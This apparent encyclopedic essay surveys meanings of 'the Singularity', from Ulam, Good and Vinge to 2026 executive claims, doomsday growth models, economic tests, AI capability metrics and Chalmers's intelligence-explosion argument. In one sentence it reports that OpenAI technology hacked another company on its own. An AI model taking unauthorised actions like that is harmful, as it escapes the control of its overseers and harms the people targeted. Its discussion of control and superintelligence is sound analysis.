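# Three meanings of the Singularity, and whether unenhanced humans would have to rely on others to understand the world

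## Where the word comes from and its three meanings

"The Singularity" is a predicted break in human history caused by technology, but people disagree about what the break would consist of. Some mean accelerating change, in which technological progress feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. Others mean an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter minds. Still others mean a prediction horizon, a point past which nobody today can foresee events because minds smarter than ours will be shaping them. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists have used the word since the 1950s, and in 2026 the heads of several technology companies said the Singularity had begun.

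People who use the word often also claim that humans who do not enhance their own intelligence could not understand the world after the Singularity, and would have to rely on enhanced people or machines to understand it for them. Whether that follows depends a good deal on which of the three meanings is intended.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as people knew them, could not continue. The passage is about the speed of technological progress and does not mention thinking machines. Sandberg (2009) opens *An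 overview of models of technological singularity* with it.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

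Vernor Vinge, a professor of mathematics and computer science who also wrote science fiction, connected the word with machine intelligence in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This worried him partly as a science fiction writer, because stories set among the stars require extrapolation, and he thought that realistic extrapolation that far ahead had become impossible.

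Ten years later, Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: single computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two routes enhance people, and he guessed that building up from human minds would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

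The essay covers all three meanings in a few paragraphs. Greater-than-human intelligence makes progress much faster, that progress includes the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale, and the result is a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge ranked superhuman intelligence first, calling it "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He did not count von Neumann as a full forerunner because von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

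In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, so many readers have taken Vinge to mean that something becomes infinite. He later denied this outright, saying he meant only that a smooth, simple model stops working and a more complicated description has to replace it. Sandberg complains that the misreading has let people dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

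Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a general audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses it for a period, not a moment, in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases his argument on exponential growth curves, which he also uses to predict dates. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a near-complete merging of humans and computers around 2045. His version leaves open what happens to people who decline to merge.

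Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark appeared a quarter of a century before Vinge's *Omni* piece, and Vinge himself quotes it. If the remark counts as the first use of the word, the original meaning is much closer to accelerating change than to the prediction horizon. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) instead credits Vinge with the word, and concludes that the prediction horizon is the original meaning. Vinge can claim to have linked the word to superhuman minds.

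### Three schools, each with a modest and a strong claim

Yudkowsky mainly wanted to separate ideas that writers after Vinge had conflated. He identified three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The distinction between core and strong claims is the useful part, because most of the disagreement is about what the strong claims add.

The core claim of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People underestimate future change because they expect about as much of it as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

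Yudkowsky calls one school the "event horizon," though "prediction horizon" is a plainer name. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a technology that improves on human intelligence would make a future different in kind, stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since a person must play at its level to know where it will move.

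The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their added ability to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would start to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and it would produce superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans, before reaching physical limits.

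According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another. He does not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. Accelerating change lets someone improve on human intelligence sooner. Improved intelligence makes the future different in kind, and it can also produce further improvements in intelligence, which speed up change.

The strong claims, however, contradict each other. His example is a forecast of what computers will be like in 2099, made by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The forecast contradicts the strong prediction horizon, because it depends on what a supposedly unpredictable mind will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once minds ran at transistor speed.

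Those are two of the three possible clashes. He leaves the third, between unpredictability and the explosion, to the reader, but it seems just as real. Predicting that the ascent will surge upward until it reaches physical limits means forecasting what smarter-than-human minds will do. No one can justify that forecast if the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist.

The three schools conflict, however, only once smarter-than-human minds exist. Until then, a forecaster can extrapolate from past trends without contradicting either of the other schools. A believer in the other two strong claims could therefore accept Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, but not his forecast for 2045, because by his own account the machines will by then have had about fifteen years to alter the trend.

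The core ideas also support one another, but each can be true while another is false. Sandberg gives a small model in which machines overtake people without accelerating. Human intelligence stays fixed at X, while machine intelligence starts far below X and grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines reach the human level at t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate. Sandberg adds that people might still see a sudden leap, because they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Very fast progress could also occur without any mind smarter than ours, through molecular manufacturing, which builds products atom by atom.

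### Two older ways of dividing the subject

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three meanings before Yudkowsky did, in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. Verticality is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can foresee almost nothing. Sandberg credits Bostrom with first noticing that most uses fall into these three groups.

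In the 1990s, Sandberg had proposed a different set of three meanings, which the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reported. The first is the transcension, in which people become more than human and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading (copying a mind into a computer). The second is the inflection point, when progress reaches its highest speed and then starts to slow. The third is the prediction horizon, or wall, the date after which the world becomes too strange to predict or understand. The table shows the three divisions side by side.

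| What the break consists of | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster change | Accelerating change | Verticality (partial match) | No counterpart |
| Smarter minds | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence (no loop required) | Transcension (partial match) |
| Loss of foresight | Event horizon | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon |
| Change at its peak, then slowing | Mentioned and rejected | No counterpart | Inflection point |

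Only the loss of foresight appears in all three, and its strength varies. Bostrom took unpredictability to mean that knowledge of the later world is impossible, which is Yudkowsky's strong claim and goes well beyond his core claim. The terms in the top row match less closely than they seem to. Verticality concerns how fast change becomes, while accelerating change concerns how it reaches that speed. A sudden jump would be vertical without a period of acceleration, and a gentle exponential would accelerate without becoming vertical. Human engineers could build Bostrom's superintelligence through ordinary research, with no feedback loop, and Sandberg's transcension is a change in people themselves.

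Yudkowsky seems to have rejected the inflection point too quickly. He saw only a definition in it, with no premises and no conclusion, but Sandberg later attached an argument to it. Suppose that there is a finite stock K of useful facts and that new ones get harder to find as the stock runs down. Knowledge X then grows by the logistic equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where r sets the pace. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at X = K/2, when half of everything knowable is known, and levels off as X nears K. This argument has a premise one can dispute, and it concludes that the break is a brief passage from ignorance to a plateau.

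By 2009 Sandberg's list had grown to nine meanings. Besides those in the table, it includes technology that speeds up its own development, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and progress that literally reaches infinity, which few if any writers find plausible. He still saw three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Later writers have mostly kept to these. LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these debates took place, bases its entry on Yudkowsky's schools, and *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* divides the field the same way, then covers only the intelligence explosion.

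Bostrom also asked a question that shows why it matters to separate these meanings. If technology advances extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, but people can still predict a fair amount about what comes next, was there no singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge got wrong?

Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other. Vinge's texts support both answers. The *Omni* piece defines the singularity by its impenetrability, so by that standard none would have occurred. Under the 1993 essay's definition, which is based on superhuman intelligence, there would have been a singularity, but Vinge had misdescribed it. In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge treated verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which fits the later definition. He still had the intuition that superhuman minds would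 be unknowable, but admitted that a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him.

Bostrom objected to building unpredictability into the definition of the Singularity because it creates a mental block. If nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good one. Defining the Singularity as the point where the world passes beyond human comprehension also assumes that unenhanced people could not understand that world, and anyone who uses this definition still has to argue that such a point will come.

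### What people meant by it in 2025 and 2026

The AI alignment community, which works to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, no longer uses the word much, according to AISafety.info, a site that introduces the field. The site lists the word as an inconsistent term. Company heads, meanwhile, have taken it up.

The best-known case is *The Gentle Singularity* by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2025), which opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's sense, this should mean that we can no longer foresee the future. But Altman then remarks that things are so far much less weird than one would expect, whereas the event-horizon school predicts weirdness. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, Altman's claim describes an early stage of the intelligence explosion.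 Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that Altman wrote only of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code entirely on its own. Altman left open whether each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, as the strong claim requires.

Thirteen months later, in July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. He had earlier used the word in a different sense, but this time he meant accelerating change, which he described as one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point.

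Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined the singularity more carefully in a speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He used the word to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of its start, and pointed to AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and to systems that run laboratory equipment remotely.

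The definition requires AI to drive accelerating change, but this acceleration differs from the kind Kurzweil describes. Kurzweil extends an existing trend, whereas Clark told his audience that research productivity had been falling for half a century, so the acceleration he expects would be a reversal. He also quoted Vinge's sentence that progress will be much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives" it. Vinge's prediction therefore depends on such intelligence existing. Clark's examples are of AI working at the frontier of particular sciences, which is impressive but still some way short of the general superhuman intelligence Vinge had in mind.

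Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, use the word most loosely. In August 2026 they told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, while granting that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports company figures showing that incorporations through Stripe's service for founding companies more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart at the same stage. Census data show that one-person firms have risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat.

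These numbers show a striking fall in the cost of starting a business alone. They do not measure machine self-improvement or the limits of prediction, and a jump within one year cannot show that change is self-reinforcing. The closest precedent for using the word this way is one Transpolitica finds at Singularity University, a teaching organisation, where it refers to a fast-improving technology disrupting an industry, as when digital photography displaced film.

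Such speakers would have to be more exact under one academic definition. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, following work by Eden and colleagues from 2012, defines a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The Collisons have a quantity and one year of faster growth. Clark's quantity is the pace of science, and he does argue for the discontinuity. This definition does not include loss of foresight, unless one counts it as part of the discontinuity.

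In July 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the term, and he went through several definitions himself. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with them, and can still see some way ahead. In October, after his article, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which strengthens Clark's case about the pace of science. The release barely affects Marcus's points about merging and control, because those concern different meanings of the word.

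Bostrom has also returned to the subject, using the black hole in yet another way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he compared the present to falling past an event horizon: whoever crosses it can never return, yet everything around them looks the same as before. Here the horizon is a point of no return, which people could cross whether or not they could foresee what lay ahead. Bostrom did not claim that the crossing had happened. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI, but thought that it still lacked the capacity to go on learning from experience.

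## Historical growth curves and accelerating change

Accelerating change is the easiest of the three meanings to test because it is a claim about the past as well as the future. The test requires some care because two steepening curves can look much the same on a graph even if only one of them reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, so that N = N₀ + bt. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage each year, so that dN/dt = rN and N = N₀e^(rt). It then doubles every (ln 2)/r years, which is about 35 years at 2% a year. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date, because infinitely many doublings of 35 years each would take infinite time.

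In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case, doubling the size doubles the percentage rate, so dN/dt = kN². Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N = 1/N₀ − kt. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kN₀), when N becomes infinite. Rearranging gives N = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/k. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. A hundred years before t*, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

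If dN/dt = kN^(1+ε), N reaches infinity at a finite date for any ε greater than zero, so the exponent does not have to be 2. But the growth rate can keep rising while N stays finite on every date, as it does when N is the double exponential e^(e^t).

No real population or economy can become infinite, so even if a hyperbola fits past growth well, the only safe forecast is that it will stop fitting before t*, the time at which the curve goes to infinity.

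### The equation that ran out on 13 November 2026

The best-known case is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in milk bottles. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate. They reasoned that a larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote this rate as a = a₀N^(1/m) and estimated m from the data. If m is 1, this gives the earlier equation, dN/dt = kN².

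For their 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted N = K/τ^m, where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until "doomsday". The fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, m = 0.990 ± 0.009, and a doomsday at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, with a typical deviation from the data of about 7%. Because m is close to 1, the curve is nearly a pure hyperbola. The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, but naming the exact day, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, was obviously a joke given an error of five and a half years either way.

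Two of the constants the paper derives from this fit do not match its own formulas. It lists the doubling time as 0.445τ, but the general expression a page earlier, (1 − 2^(−1/m))τ, comes to 0.503τ, about half the remaining time, as expected for a hyperbola. It also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but the formula yields about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the curve or the date.

The table compares the formula's values with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures for 1960, 1974 and 1987 are United Nations milestones listed by the website FindEasy. Those for 2000 and 2020 are interpolated between milestones.

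| Start of year | Formula | Actual | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 3.4 |

For the start of 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people. The actual number this year is around 8.3 billion.

For a long time, world population stayed ahead of the supposedly absurd forecast. Umpleby reported this in a 1987 *Science* article, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms found it was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The historian Alan MacEachern puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993, according to Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026). The economist Javier Birchenall puts it in the 1980s, and the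 mathematical biologist Joel Cohen thinks the pattern stopped holding almost as soon as the forecast came out.

They can all be right, because some describe the size of the population and others its growth rate. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula gives only 1.55% for that year, which is why the population got ahead of it. But the formula's rate had to keep rising, while the real rate fell. The population milestones imply growth of 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, against the formula's 2.1%, and 1.5% between 1987 and 1999, against almost 3%. The population's early lead hid this problem for about two decades, so anyone who checked only the population size would have called the model a success well after its mechanism had failed.

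The mechanism failed because the population boom came from falling death rates, a point the demographer Dean Spears makes in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, but death rates can only fall so far. Once most children survive, families have fewer of them, and education, city life and contraception also lower birth rates. A larger population may still have produced more ideas and wealth, but the added wealth no longer made the population grow faster.

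Spears says there was never any reason to expect such growth to continue. Cohen gives von Foerster more credit, saying that he "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that holding the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and they proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to do it. No such mechanism was built, but the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. China and India used coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen without it. The population is still growing because death rates have also dropped and large generations have grown up to have children. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

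The curve also fits the distant past less well than its creators believed. They said that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko refitted the history with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth began as a slow exponential, multiplying the population by e (about 2.7) every 2,080 years, then gradually became faster than exponential, and accelerated again around 1700. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also by Yakovenko, reports that only this last stretch is hyperbolic, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev puts the start of the good fit earlier, at 1600, and its end around the middle of the twentieth century.

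On either dating, a law that supposedly covered two thousand years held for only three or four centuries. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Birchenall says the researchers treated a temporary demographic change as a timeless law.

An essay broadcast by SSC Podcast (2019) connects this history to the technological Singularity. It treats the feedback between people and ideas as having been on course for a real singularity, which falling birth rates prevented. That leaves open whether something other than people, such as AI that does research, could restore the feedback.

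### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claims that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage builds the tools for the next. Evolution produced brains, brains produced technology, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. This argument does not depend on population. He concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure assumes that the pace doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the pace reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace instead rises continuously within each decade, the total is somewhat under 15,000.

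He supports the law with two kinds of chart, and they are not equally good evidence.

The first kind tracks computing power per dollar. Kurzweil plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting around 1900 with electromechanical calculators and continuing through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but his points bend slightly upwards. He reads this as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth.

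In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil extended the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy a machine with the raw capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049. *The Singularity Is Near* uses the same sort of extrapolation to date the Singularity to 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, which he judges enough to transform human life. The date is not a t* like von Foerster's, because even a double exponential never becomes infinite.

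These charts rest on measurements, whatever one makes of the step from calculations per second to intelligence.

For the second kind of chart, Kurzweil takes milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long each took to arrive against how long ago it happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Critics objected that he had picked the events to suit the line. He replied by plotting fifteen lists drawn up by other people and institutions, and they showed much the same trend.

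That is a fair answer to the charge that he made up the pattern. But other people's lists can share a bias toward recent events, which people remember in more detail. A historian in the year 3000, for example, might not list the personal computer and the internet separately.

The chart's construction also helps produce the slope. The gap between one past milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first milestone to today, so gaps near the right-hand edge have to be short. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart converges on whatever date it is drawn. For example, a chart drawn in 1900 would have converged on 1900.

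The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has a more awkward objection, because he had worked with similar milestone lists before Kurzweil's book appeared. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he used the spacing between milestones in thirteen sets to measure how fast complexity was growing. This method works only if the milestones are equally important, and importance has no standard unit of measurement. Modis provisionally accepted that assumption and fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which has the same S-shape as Sandberg's model of a finite stock of facts. He preferred the logistic fit, which implied that the rate of change had peaked by about the time he was writing and would then decline.

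The same kind of data can support either runaway acceleration or a slowdown that has already begun, because the early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential and the data that would distinguish the two curves do not exist yet.

Kurzweil grants that every individual technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that growth across the whole succession stays exponential because a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This pattern has held in computing for more than a century, but that doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will be ready in time. Modis in effect applies the S-curve to the whole succession.

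Alexander Chislenko, a writer on the future of technology, raised a different problem in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. First, he recalled, people watched the population explosion, which obeyed its hyperbolic "law" for a while. When that slowed they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed they looked to expansion into space. Then they turned to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought this was natural, because the quantities about to peak are the hottest trends of their day, and all of history then looks like a preparation for that particular explosion. (He also remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.)

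Accurate growth charts can still be weak evidence that change in general is accelerating, because people can choose which quantities to chart. Some quantity in the economy is always growing exponentially. To show general acceleration, one would have to choose the quantity in advance and keep to it.

### Tests on economic output

Total economic output is a reasonable measure of whether change is accelerating. Economists chose it long before the Singularity debate, and any technology that transforms human life should eventually affect it.

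In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found that a sequence of a few exponentials fits estimates of world output over the past two million years well. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry, so growth sped up by a factor of about 280 at the first change and 60 at the second. If a third change were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months, though Hanson's own fit in 2000 gave a doubling time of days.

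Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and it is hard to call it more than that, since it generalises from two transitions. In his alternative to the hyperbola, growth is steady for long periods and then jumps, and the steady periods contain no sign of the next jump.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested the hyperbolic picture statistically in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. A deterministic curve such as von Foerster's treats every departure from the line as measurement error, whereas Roodman's model lets random shocks affect later growth, so that a plague or a burst of invention has lasting effects. The model allowed for either exponential or faster-than-exponential growth, and the fitted growth was clearly faster than exponential. On average, each 1% rise in output went with a rise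 of about 0.55% in the growth rate. Projected forward, the model reaches infinity with a median date of 2047.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He shows that a version of the model with a finite natural resource can collapse instead of exploding. He also notes that growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted, the same way the 1960 formula failed.

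Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so estimates for such dates are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence. For most of the period, Roodman and Hanson are therefore both fitting the same rough population estimates that von Foerster used. Their results add less independent support for hyperbolic growth than one would expect from such a long series.

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked about the present instead. If computing is about to cause explosive growth, there should be early signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* he worked out what those signs would be, mainly from American data.

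One group of tests concerns what people buy. Information gets cheaper very fast, but this can speed up growth across the whole economy only if people spend a growing share of their income on information. If that share shrinks as the price falls, the parts of the economy that improve slowly, such as haircuts and housing, come to dominate, and overall growth stays low. The other group concerns production. If machines can replace workers easily enough, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and productivity growth should speed up.

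Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating, for instance. Capital's share had been rising, as the hypothesis predicts, but so slowly that it would take around a century to reach the threshold. Nordhaus first circulated the work in 2015 and published it in 2021, so it doesn't cover the AI systems of the past few years. The tests can still be repeated on current data, which would provide better evidence about a singularity than most of the milestones executives mention.

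*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) helps explain why better tools have not led to faster growth. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, and measures both for the American economy and for particular cases, including computer chips, crop yields and medicine. In nearly every case, the number of researchers rose sharply while each produced less. For the whole economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. Sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

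Kurzweil's best chart, the one for computing, shows a straight line, but the industry has kept it straight by adding researchers at an exponential rate. Hanson made a similar point in 1998, when he observed that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems got harder at the same time. If the feedback in Kurzweil's law were strong enough to sustain progress on its own, the number of researchers would not have had to grow so much.

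The finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not rule out accelerating growth. Growth then depends on how fast the research workforce can expand. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but machine researchers might take less time. Whether that would be enough to accelerate growth is a question about the intelligence explosion, and we cannot answer it from historical data.

### Recent measurements of AI

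Chislenko guessed in 1998 that people would lose interest in computing power too, and start to watch indicators of "cognitive strength". He expected these to be non-numeric, but two numerical ones now get most of the attention.

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Any single test of AI models is useful only for a short time, because a test that is too hard for every model in one year may be too easy for the best ones two years later. The index combines results from many tests by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so Epoch can place old and new models on the same scale even if they have few tests in common.

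On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is a gain of 17 points in 13 months, so the rate changed once, around the spring of 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

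The units of such a scale are a statistical convention, so steady progress on it is not necessarily linear. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 130 to 140 in any sense that matters outside the tests. Modis had much the same problem with his milestones. A change of pace within the scale is more meaningful than the shape of the line.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the model can work unsupervised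 for an hour, or that it would do as well on messier work.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time.

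Doubling times can show whether growth is hyperbolic, because on a hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the one before. METR's figures show one large drop in the doubling time around 2024, and the later estimates show no sign of a second. This looks more like Hanson's change from one exponential to a faster one, on a much smaller scale, than like von Foerster's curve. However, a few years of data are weak evidence, and the last part of the series is the least reliable.

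METR (May 2026) estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length and longer, but it has few that take an expert several days because they are expensive to write and to time. Once a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, and a slightly different choice of either can change it substantially. METR also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If the doubling time has shortened again since the spring of 2026, METR could not detect it with these tasks.

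## Models and measurements of an intelligence explosion

Rapid progress in AI counts as an intelligence explosion only if AI itself is producing the progress. For decades people could argue about this only in the abstract. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, so outsiders can check parts of the argument.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. His argument for an explosion has two steps: a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed could design still better ones. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes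 that the repetition in the second step is only implicit in Good's text, and it is the step that needs the most support. If the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the second designs one that is 5% more intelligent, the third 2.5%, and so on, then every machine designs a better successor, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), filled this gap with a version of the argument that has three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents the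 next step, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

As Prinz (2013) summarises it, the first premise assumes that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually emulate it. The second assumes that they create AI by a method they can extend. Chalmers points out that some methods can't be extended. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. An exact computer copy of a brain might have the same limitation, because engineers could make one without learning what makes the brain intelligent.

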